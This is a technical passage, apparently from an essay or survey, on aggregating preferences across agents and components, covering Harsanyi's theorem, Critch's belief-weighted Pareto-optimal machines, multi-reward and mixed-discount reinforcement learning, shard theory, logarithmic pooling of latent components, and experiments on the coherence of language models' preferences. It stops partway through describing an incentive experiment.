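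By the argument about the Pareto frontier, such a policy maximises $w_1E_1[U_1]+w_2E_2[U_2]$ for some weights that aren't negative, where each party calculates its expectation from its own beliefs. Suppose the machine makes an observation $o$ before it acts. Each party's expectation is then an average over the possible observations, in which $o$ counts in proportion to the probability $P_j(o)$ that party $j$ gave it. The machine can choose a separate action for each observation, so it maximises the total by choosing, once it has seen $o$, the action $a$ with the highest value of

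$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Over many steps, $P_j(o)$ becomes the probability that party $j$ assigned to the whole sequence of observations, given the machine's actions. So the machine uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party, and multiplies the party's weight by $P_j(o)$.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice assigns a 90 per cent probability to the robot's sensor registering the cake as red and 10 per cent to green, while Bob assigns the reverse. With equal initial weights, the robot compares its options as follows, omitting a common factor of one half.

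| Division | Alice | Bob | Weighted total after red | Weighted total after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Before the robot looks, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe this policy as a bet on the colour, which neither Alice nor Bob would otherwise care about. The bet is better than an even split only if their beliefs differ enough. If Alice gave red 60 per cent and Bob gave it 40 per cent, the bet would be worth only 18 to each, and the robot would split the cake.

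No fixed weights reproduce the bet. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$ whatever the colour, giving everything to Alice scores $30r$, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Bob gets the whole cake if $r$ is below ⅓, Alice gets it if $r$ is above ⅔, and they split it if $r$ is in between. At exactly ⅔, splitting and giving Alice everything score the same, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Bob would still get at most half the cake, and could expect at most 20. The same holds at ⅓ with the names exchanged.

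If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are equal after every observation and don't affect the choice. The agent then maximizes the expectation of $w_1U_1+w_2U_2$ with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's form.

Shifting weights also caused the trouble at the gate, where the robot would have had to give speed four times as much weight as safety in one state and a quarter as much in the other. Critch's machine also changes its weights with the state, so it has no single ranking of the ways to divide a cake that holds for both colours. Its policy is also a clear case of spurious unanimity, because anyone with a single belief about the colour will calculate that the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined average of 30, while the even split gives them 40.

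### An agent that changes its goal

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tried the idea on a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. The two parties wanted the agent to reach different goals. The first believed every move would succeed, while the second believed each move had a 0.2 probability of failing.

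When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal, but after eight moves it turned and headed for the first party's. Each success multiplied the first party's weight, relative to the second's, by 1/0.8, so eight of them raised it about sixfold. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had assigned failure zero probability, so its weight fell to zero permanently.

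The experiment also included 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the losing party would expect as the run went on. The second party's expectations fell sharply once the agent turned, and the first party's collapsed at the first failed move. Desai and colleagues were concerned that a losing party might then want to withdraw. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that people would accept such terms at all, since people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

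Within a single agent, a component's weight falling to zero is more worrying than a component withdrawing. If a robot's component for avoiding collisions were certain of something that turned out to be false, its weight would fall to zero, and the robot would permanently stop giving weight to avoiding collisions.

### Whether parts of one agent can disagree

If Speed and Safety are two reward functions in a program with one map of the town, they can't disagree about the gate, because only the program makes forecasts. The weights then stay fixed, at least as far as beliefs are concerned. (Components that discount later rewards at different rates cause another problem.)

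Disagreement is easier to imagine if each component has learned its own estimate of how well a route will serve it. Speed may have learned its estimates in the mornings, when the gate is usually open, and Safety in the evenings, when it is usually shut. Neither component has to represent the gate, because the value each assigns to the canal path can contain an implicit forecast about it.

Such a disagreement may not last. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing about an event once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Critch therefore has to assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. Critch calls this assumption unrealistic when Alice knows that Bob has seen things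 she hasn't, and suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information. Parts of one agent could presumably share what they have learned easily, and may then have few disagreements left to bet on.

Shifting weights also don't show that components hold different beliefs. The whole's choices reveal only the product of a component's weight and its probability for a state, so the robot at the gate might equally have components that both give the open gate a probability of one half, but care about different things depending on whether it is open. The bidding powers of the two shards in the rooms with the doughnut and the mirror are ambiguous in the same way. Critch's rule would produce their ratios of 10 to 1 and 1 to 10 from equal initial weights if the shard for eating had given the doughnut room a probability of 10/11 and the other shard had given it 1/11.

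The two explanations do imply different behavior over a sequence of rooms. Under Critch's rule, influence depends on everything the agent has observed. If the shards treat visits as independent and the agent sees the doughnut room and then the mirror room, the two shifts cancel and the shards have equal weight. If bidding power depends only on the present room, the ratio of their weights will be 1 to 10. An experimenter could therefore vary the order of the rooms and see whether earlier ones still affect the agent's choices.

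### A whole with beliefs of its own

Under Critch's rule, ordinary learning changes what an agent pursues as well as what it expects. Suppose the robot finds the gate open three mornings in a row, and each component had treated the mornings as independent and assigned each the same probabilities as before. Each morning multiplies Speed's weight relative to Safety's by four, so from equal weights the ratio reaches 64 to 1. The robot would then accept a guaranteed collision to raise its chance of arriving early by 2 percentage points. Safety has lost its influence because it was wrong about the gate, which has no bearing on how serious collisions are.

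Critch suggests that a Pareto-optimal machine acts as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in. In one, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to pursue. In the other, the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utility function. The machine's weights are the probabilities of these worlds, and it updates them by Bayes's rule. The correlation between how the world works and what is worth pursuing is a fiction of the mathematics, but Critch speculates that a person who implicitly acted this way might feel they were answering a moral question by observing the world. It might be reasonable to trust an aim more because the outlook it belongs to has predicted well, but only given some reason to think that more accurate beliefs go with better aims, and Pareto optimality doesn't provide one.

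Alternatively, the whole can use its own beliefs to judge every component's interests. If the robot's camera indicates a 50 per cent chance that the gate is open, the canal path is worth only 0.5 to each component, and the robot takes the high street, which is worth 0.6 to each. This overrides a preference that both components hold, but if the camera is reliable, they hold it only because they are misinformed. Pareto indifference can then apply to the preferences that the components would have if they shared the robot's probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem again gives fixed weights. The components contribute only their aims to this weighting, but if one of them has useful evidence, the robot can use it to improve its forecast without giving that component's aims more weight.

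Two firms building a robot together might not accept this. Each would judge the contract by its own forecasts, and could refuse to sign if the robot would rely on someone else's. Critch's theorem describes what they would have to agree on so that neither could do better without the other doing worse. If a designer put Speed and Safety in the same robot, they would have no contract to refuse, and the designer would have no reason to make the robot's concern for safety depend on a bet between them.

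## Several rewards and discount rates in one reinforcement learner

Components that assign the same probability to every event can still differ in how much they value future rewards. Reinforcement learning is a good setting for studying this because the designer sets each component's discount rate.

At each step, the learner is in some *state*, such as waiting at a junction with a parcel on board, and takes an *action*, such as turning left. A *policy* specifies the probability of each action in each state. After every action the learner receives a numerical *reward*. Its *discount factor*, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A policy's *return* is the expected value of

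$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, and not on what happened earlier. Standard algorithms maximise the return on one Markovian reward, so a designer who starts with several needs to know whether a single one can replace them.

### One reward in place of several

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider objectives that rank policies by their returns on several rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, all with the same discount factor. The objective can be any rule that turns the returns into a ranking. If some Markovian reward produces that ranking of all policies, they prove, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards,

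$$R(s,a)=w_1R_1(s,a)+\dots+w_kR_k(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action.

Such an objective satisfies Pareto indifference by construction, because it ranks two policies equally whenever they have the same return on every reward. The theorem therefore gives no reason to accept Pareto indifference. The theorem doesn't cover the robot that gets a tip for a perfect delivery. A designer can easily write a Markovian reward that includes the tip, but the resulting ranking isn't a function of Speed's and Safety's returns.

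The result resembles Harsanyi's, with policies in place of lotteries, but doesn't follow from it. The outcomes are complete histories of what the learner did, and there are infinitely many of them even if it only ever chooses between two actions. Harsanyi's premises also cover every lottery over outcomes, whereas a learner can produce only the lotteries that some policy leads to in its environment, so there may be no policy that produces the shifted lottery used in the orthogonality proof. As Skalse and Abate note, Harsanyi's theorem can fail under these looser conditions.

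They avoid both problems by calculating, for each state and action, how many times a policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later times discounted. The return on any Markovian reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. With finitely many states and actions, the list of counts is finite and can replace the list of probabilities in the earlier proof. A policy that takes every available action with positive probability replaces the uniform lottery, so any small shift in its counts that the environment permits gives the counts of another policy. (Skalse and Abate start from an arbitrary policy, but if that policy never takes some available action, its counts lie at the edge of the set of possible counts, where some shifts are impossible.) If a shift leaves every component's return unchanged, it must also leave the whole's return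 unchanged, and the weights follow as before.

### Objectives that no single reward expresses

Suppose the robot has three options each day. It can take a fast route, which earns one unit of Speed's reward, take a careful route, which earns one unit of Safety's reward, or stay in the depot and earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning one unit every day gives a return of 10.

A robot that ranks policies by the lower of the two returns, as the fair-chances robot ranked lotteries, prefers tossing a coin between the routes each day to always taking either one. No single Markovian reward gives this ranking, because the coin-tossing policy's return under such a reward is halfway between the other two and can't exceed both. A single reward can reproduce a ranking by the lower return in an environment where one component's return is never higher than the other's, because the lower return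 is then always that component's.

Strict priority fails because, as with the safety-first robot, no positive weight on Speed is small enough.

A weighted sum cannot represent a threshold rule either. Suppose the robot should maximise Speed's return if Safety's return is at least 5, and should otherwise maximise Safety's. The ranking depends only on Safety's return below the threshold and only on Speed's above it, so both weights would have to be zero, and the robot would be indifferent to everything.

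These results concern the ranking of all policies. Finding a reward that makes one particular policy optimal is much easier. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the designer can reward those actions and no others. More generally, *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) cites work that applies the earlier argument about the Pareto frontier to the discounted counts to show that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards with all weights positive. Skalse and Abate want the full ranking because learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy. The reward must therefore correctly rank the inferior policies they do find.

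The returns in these examples are expectations. A robot's objective might instead depend on the lower of the two totals it actually collects, and it would then need to remember its past rewards. In an example from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), an agent first receives four units of one reward or four of the other, with equal probability, and its best next action depends on which it received. A standard solution is to add the rewards received so far to the state, but the agent may then need to keep receiving reward signals after training.

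Even a single component can have preferences that no Markovian reward expresses. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least ½ and two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories the same way, their discounted totals differ only in scale and zero point. So a component that is risk-averse about its total reward, such as one that maximises the expected logarithm of that total, has a utility function on histories but no Markovian reward. Harsanyi's theorem can cover such a component, but Skalse and Abate's doesn't. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps the reward unchanged and varies how the learner combines rewards over time, for instance by taking the largest one instead of the discounted sum.

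### A procrastinator with consistent components

Skalse and Abate assume that all the rewards have the same discount factor. Pitis gives an example in which the discount factors differ. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5 to one component, whose discount factor is 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 to the other, whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent's overall value is the sum of the two components' returns.

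| Plan | Play's return | Work's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, while playing tomorrow, seen from today, would gain only 0.25 and lose 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent postpones work for another day. It ends up always playing, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans every day.

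Neither component ever changes its mind. The reversal comes from adding them, because play's value fades faster than work's.

Foresight alone doesn't help this agent. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) contrasts keeping to the initial self's plan with following an equilibrium policy, where the agent never has reason to deviate on a single day, given what it will do on the others. If the procrastinator's policy can't depend on the past, its only equilibrium is to play every day, because playing adds more today and today's choice doesn't affect later ones. With a memory, it could instead work every day, expecting that a single lapse would lead to playing forever. A lapse would then be worth 1.00, and continuing to work 3.00.

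### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. The objects of preference are now combinations of a starting state and a policy, and lotteries over them. Each component satisfies the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency. A method of combining the components should then meet four conditions:

- the whole satisfies the expected-utility axioms;
- the whole is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it ranks two ways of continuing after an action in the same order before and after taking that action;
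- Pareto indifference holds;
- the method works for any preferences the components may have, and every component can affect the result.

No method meets all four, provided that there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

To see why, take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow on. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences in their value to the two components, as measured tomorrow. Measured today, these differences are $\gamma_1d_1$ and $\gamma_2d_2$. By Harsanyi's theorem, the whole's difference today is therefore

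$$w_1\gamma_1d_1+w_2\gamma_2d_2.$$

Dynamic consistency, together with the expected-utility axioms, gives the whole a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own. Its difference today is then $\gamma$ times its difference tomorrow:

$$\gamma\,(w_1d_1+w_2d_2).$$

The two expressions must be equal for every such pair of plans. If only the first component is indifferent tomorrow, then $d_1=0$ and so $\gamma_2=\gamma$. A pair that leaves only the second component indifferent gives $\gamma_1=\gamma$. The components must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the fourth condition.

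The argument has the same form as the one about the gate, where Speed and Safety assigned different probabilities to each state. Discounting weights a component's rewards by date, much as probabilities weight them by state. If the components' discount factors are equal, the conflict disappears and a weighted sum of Markovian rewards is again a Markovian reward.

Giving up continuity also removes the conflict. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, and adds the condition that past events don't affect the ranking of future ones. An agent with such preferences has a Markovian reward made up of several numbers, which it compares in order of priority. A matrix replaces the single discount factor, and each level of priority can have its own discount factor. So a robot that puts Safety strictly first can have a discount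 factor of 0.5 for Safety and 0.9 for Speed without reversing a plan. A day's delay shrinks differences in safety more than differences in speed, but any difference in safety still determines its choice.

### Remembering the past

The proof used the same weights today and tomorrow. Pitis's remedy is to let them depend on the agent's history. If $w_i'$ is component $i$'s weight after the action, the two expressions agree when

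$$\gamma\,w_i'=\gamma_i\,w_i.$$

Each component's weight is thus multiplied by its own discount factor each day. If play and work both start with weight 1, their weights after one day are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned.

The agent needs to store only one extra number per component, which it multiplies at each step by $\gamma_i/\gamma$, the ratio of the component's discount factor to the whole's. Storing the full past instead would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the record. If the whole's discount factor is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. The reward for playing is then 0.5 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while the reward for working stays at 0.3. This reward is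 Markovian once the state includes the extra numbers, but not on the original states. The axioms don't determine $\gamma$, and Pitis regards the choice as an open normative question.

When the discount factors are constant, the extra numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so the agent's plan only needs to keep track of time. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies such plans for an agent acting on behalf of several people. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can renovate once, at a cost of 1 million each in that year, and then earn 6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓.

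| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate the hotel at once and Bob never would, but the weighted sum of their utilities is highest if they wait exactly two years. An agent that recalculated every year with the original weights would always choose to wait two more years, so it would never renovate.

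Bahmani and colleagues prove that a best plan needs no memory beyond a step counter. After a finite number of steps, it follows the best policy for the most patient party and considers the others' interests only to break ties. This change can come late if the discount factors are close. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the less patient party's interest prevails in any decision during the first 762 steps. They also show that it is NP-hard to determine whether a policy without memory can reach a given total, whereas an algorithm can find the best plan with a counter in polynomial time unless the discount factors are extremely close.

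### Discount rates in economics

Economists had already found the same conflict in groups. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Stéphane Zuber proved that if social preferences satisfy the Pareto principle, do not depend on the past and are consistent over time, they must be a linear combination of individual utilities. If they are also stationary, meaning that delaying two options by the same amount of time never changes their ranking, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

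Zuber allowed each person to have a separate stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, reached a similar result for people who share one stream, which is closer to the case of components in a single agent. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and both get the same utility from whatever happens. Ten units today are worth 20 to the pair, and fifteen units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the fifteen. The pair is therefore biased towards the present, even though the two differ only in patience.

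Jackson and Yariv suggest that people may show this bias because they combine several motives, each of which is consistent. If there were many components with equal weights and discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on a reward $t$ steps away would be

$$\int_0^1\delta^t\,d\delta=\frac1{1+t}.$$

Components with different discount rates can together produce a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Psychologists often use such curves to describe human impatience. But a single component with a hyperbolic curve would make the same choices, so present bias is not evidence of several components. A learner with such a curve needs a policy that changes over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a method with such a policy outperformed an earlier one that didn't allow for these changes.

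Jackson and Yariv concluded that any rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must be inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that this conflates three properties. *Time consistency* means that today's ranking of plans starting tomorrow still holds tomorrow. *Time invariance* means that the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date. *Stationarity* means that, at any one date, putting the same first day in front of two futures doesn't change their ranking. Any two of these imply the third. Combining different discount factors makes stationarity impossible, so a group has to choose between consistency and invariance, and Jackson and Yariv had assumed invariance.

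A group that chooses consistency has to change its members' weights over time. If $\beta_i$ is member $i$'s discount factor, the weight after $t$ periods must be proportional to

$$w_i\,\beta_i^{\,t},$$

which is Pitis's remedy for constant discount factors. Millner and Heal add that there is another way to describe the same preferences. Suppose each member's utility covers the whole period from the starting date, including what has already happened. The weights then never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights therefore survive different discount factors if the components keep valuing everything from the starting date. They shift only if one measures each component's utility afresh from the present, and they do so on a fixed schedule, unlike the weights in Critch's machine, which depend on whose predictions come true.

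### A short-sighted component beside a far-sighted one

Consistency over time greatly reduces the less patient component's influence. Suppose a designer gives the robot's Safety component a discount factor of 0.5, because a collision shows up within a step or two, and gives a component for keeping customers a discount factor of 0.9. Under the remedy, Safety's relative weight falls by a factor of 5/9 at every step. After ten steps it is less than 0.3 per cent of what it was, and a collision would have to be 357 times as bad for the robot to make the same sacrifice to avoid it. Collisions are as serious as before, but the robot is keeping to a ranking it had at the start, when collisions ten steps away hardly counted.

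Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a component's earlier gains should count against it later. Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally at sixty. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly. A planner who reapplied the original weights to the remaining money ten years later would want to give Ada some of Bertha's savings. That seems unfair to Bertha, and a consistent planner would leave the savings alone.

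Pitis takes the opposite view of long horizons. If each step's preferences belong to a different generation, a consistent plan makes the first generation a dictator over all the others. The robot's concern for safety is more like these generations than like Ada, because avoiding a collision this morning does not compensate for having one this afternoon.

Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At every step, the agent updates each weight as consistency requires, but then moves it part of the way back towards its original value. For the procrastinator, suppose the updated weight counts for 95 per cent and the original for 5 per cent. The agent still plays on the first day and works from then on, but play's weight settles at about 11 per cent of work's instead of falling towards zero. An unusually good opportunity to play could still lead it to play instead of work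 years later. However, the agent's plans are no longer fully consistent.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving both components the same discount factor. This is probably right for the robot, since the short horizon was only a rough way of representing the immediate effects of collisions, and a collision tomorrow matters about as much as one today. It is harder to justify for a person whose wish to play is specifically a wish to play now. Giving that wish the same discount factor as the wish to work makes the two easy to add, but it replaces the original wish with a different one.

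## Components and preferences in trained neural networks

The delivery robot's designer listed its components and gave each one a utility function, but nobody does this for a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs score well, and observers then have to infer what aims it has, if any. Research on whether a network's components meet Harsanyi's premises is mostly theoretical, while research on whether the whole network does is mostly experimental and concerns language models, which learn to predict text and now serve as assistants.

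### Whether shards have utility functions

In its simplest form, a shard is little more than a reflex, such as reaching for a lollipop on seeing one. When no lollipop is in sight, the shard has no effect on behaviour. Counting this inactivity as indifference would make the shard's preferences complete, but it wouldn't produce a single ranking. Suppose three closed doors lead to an empty room, a room where the agent will eat a lollipop, and a room where it will see a lollipop and leave it. In front of the doors the shard is inactive, so it would count as indifferent between all three outcomes. In a room with a lollipop, it favours eating it over leaving it. A utility function gives each outcome one number, so it can't rate eating and leaving the lollipop equally at the doors and unequally in the room.

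If the network has learned a model of its surroundings, a more developed shard can respond to lollipops represented in that model as well as visible ones. It might favour a plan to fetch one from the next room, or even a career that pays for many of them. Such a shard compares plans in a wide range of situations and might come close to having a utility function, as Harsanyi's premise requires. Whether a learned component meets this premise therefore depends on how far its influence extends beyond the circumstances in which it formed.

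Experiments on simple agents provide a little evidence about how such components form. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue goals with features such as colour and shape. It uses Elo scores, which rate chess players by their wins and losses, to measure how strongly each feature attracts an agent. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more goals. When two successive goals shared a feature, its attraction grew and made it harder for new values to form. The scores show which features agents tend to favour, but not whether any part of an agent ranks lotteries over one feature alone.

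Some proponents of shard theory expect shards to develop into something like an expected-utility maximiser. For example, suppose an agent has one shard for looking after dogs and another for acquiring diamonds. The dog shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, so it does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs as well as fewer diamonds. On this view, given enough time and the ability to modify itself, the agent would adopt a decision procedure that avoids such waste and uses a utility function to trade off dogs against diamonds. In a related picture, a general planning ability develops alongside the shards and searches for plans that satisfy a weighted sum of their preferences. In both cases, Harsanyi's formula might describe the agent once it has matured, even if it didn't before.

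The argument from waste covers only situations that the agent expects to meet, because working out trade-offs for any others would be wasteful. But Harsanyi's proof uses preferences about lotteries that the agent may never face. The dispute over contracts that fill gaps also showed that an agent can avoid waste without a complete ranking if it plans ahead.

Before the planning ability can add up the shards' preferences, it has to determine what they are. The lollipop reflex could become a wish for as many lollipops as possible, or a wish to eat whatever sweets turn up. These are different utility functions, so they give different sums. Critics add that shards needn't be very intelligent, so they might settle on a utility function that serves them badly in circumstances they didn't foresee. The agent as a whole would then satisfy Pareto indifference with respect to the utility functions assigned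 to the shards, but the original shards, when triggered, could still push it to act against its overall preferences.

### Components as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define components as having utility functions, which avoids the question of whether they have them. Their model starts from how a language model produces text. At each step, the network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

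In the model, a component is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. A component thus favours whatever it makes likely. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because training pushes a network to raise the log-probability of the text that actually occurs. The whole adds the components' utilities with nonnegative weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one, and converts the total back into probabilities. The result is

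$$P(o)=\frac1Z\,P_1(o)^{\beta_1}\cdots P_k(o)^{\beta_k},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(o)=\beta_1\log P_1(o)+\dots+\beta_k\log P_k(o)-\log Z,$$

which is Harsanyi's formula with $-\log Z$ as the constant. Statisticians call this way of combining distributions logarithmic pooling. The obvious alternative, linear pooling, averages the probabilities themselves.

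Lee and colleagues ask when every component benefits from joining a whole. A component benefits if its expected utility is higher under the whole's distribution over outcomes than under its own. Their construction for two components uses one outcome that both consider likely and one further outcome for each. The following numbers are for equal weights, with the construction's parameter set to 0.1.

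| Outcome | First component | Second component | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| First component's own | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Second component's own | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

On its own, each component has an expected utility of −0.333. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.204 for both, because multiplying probabilities nearly eliminates any outcome to which either component assigns a very low probability. The linear pool lowers it to −0.561 because, for each component, it raises the probability of an outcome from 0.001 to 0.05.

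With two outcomes, no logarithmic pool of two components with different distributions can help one without hurting the other, because the pooled probability of each outcome lies between the probabilities the components give it. If both favour the same outcome, giving it 60 and 90 per cent, the pooled probability is above the first component's and below the second's, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Linear pooling can't benefit every component, however many outcomes there are. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pools that benefit every component exist for any number of components, but Lee and colleagues prove that in some sets of components at least one loses whatever the weights.

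The gains in the table are a weak reason for components to combine. The first component could do better alone by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them, which would raise its expected utility to −0.133, and it would do best by always producing the shared outcome. A component that produces outcomes at the rates in its own distribution isn't maximising its expected utility, so it can gain from anything that makes the whole more likely to produce the outcomes it prefers.

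More importantly for Harsanyi's theorem, Lee and colleagues assume the weighted sum rather than deriving it from premises about preferences over lotteries. They adopt it as the established method in economics, citing Harsanyi, and note that it matches how networks add logits. If the log-probabilities in the table were utilities in Harsanyi's sense, the first component would be indifferent between getting its own outcome for certain and a lottery with a 68 per cent chance of the shared outcome and a 32 per cent chance of the second component's outcome. The rates at which it produces the three outcomes (0.899, 0.1 and 0.001) give no reason to expect this indifference. One can stipulate that the components and the whole rank lotteries by expected log-probability. Pareto indifference then holds, but only because the formula is already the weighted sum that the theorem was meant to establish.

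The model also describes a network at a single point in a text. The components and their weights may be different at the next token, so the model doesn't imply a constant rate of exchange between components across situations. It doesn't identify the components either. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zero probabilities is a logarithmic pool of arbitrarily many distinct components, even if some are fixed in advance. This is similar to how many lists of components fit one robot. They say the components need not correspond to particular circuits in a network.

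The model's best-known application is to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a network to be helpful seems to make an opposite, hostile character easier to elicit. In the model, if a helpful component gains weight while the whole's distribution stays almost the same, either an opposing component must gain weight or components similar to the helpful one must lose it, to cancel the effect. The result is sound, but training for helpfulness normally aims to change what the network does, and the larger the permitted change, the less of the effect has to be cancelled.

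### How well a language model's choices fit the axioms

Experiments on language models start with the preferences of the whole model rather than those of its components. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and then fitted utilities to the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies around an average, and the chance that one outcome is preferred to another depends on the difference between their averages relative to the variation.

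Larger models fitted this description better. They were more decisive and more consistent across different framings of the same comparison, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. The probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, violating transitivity, fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

The evidence for transitivity is stronger than the evidence for completeness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot leave two outcomes unranked, so only the earlier test with small improvements could reveal gaps in its preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports near-perfect completeness for most models and transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. Its weakest result was for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option to a menu shouldn't change how a model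 chooses between the others. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. They asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. For GPT-5.4 in its nano, mini and standard sizes, this held at every step in only 25, 54 and 41 per cent of the comparisons. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 58, 74 and 59 per cent.

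This test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Gaps in a model's preferences are unlikely to explain all the failures, though, because a model that chose equally often at every step would pass. The choice of outcomes probably explains why cycles are so much rarer than these failures. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot in value, while neighbouring versions of one statement are so close that a small inconsistency can reverse their order.

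Harsanyi's theorem needs a ranking of lotteries, which transitive choices between sure outcomes don't establish. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller in larger models, including when the probabilities were implicit. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to its expected utility over the individual candidates.

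These are the most relevant experiments on language models so far. Mazeika and colleagues derived the utilities of sure outcomes from how consistently a model chose one over another, so nothing guaranteed that those utilities would predict anything about lotteries. An average error can still hide systematic violations. Allais's hundred-ticket gamble exposes a violation of independence only because its options were chosen to do so, and a model could do well on most lotteries while failing on pairs like that one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) states the four axioms for lotteries and tests models against each separately, which suits Harsanyi's premises better than a single measure of fit.

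Even if the answers satisfied every axiom, they might not predict what the model does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

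Judges who didn't know the promised outcome compared pairs of entries.

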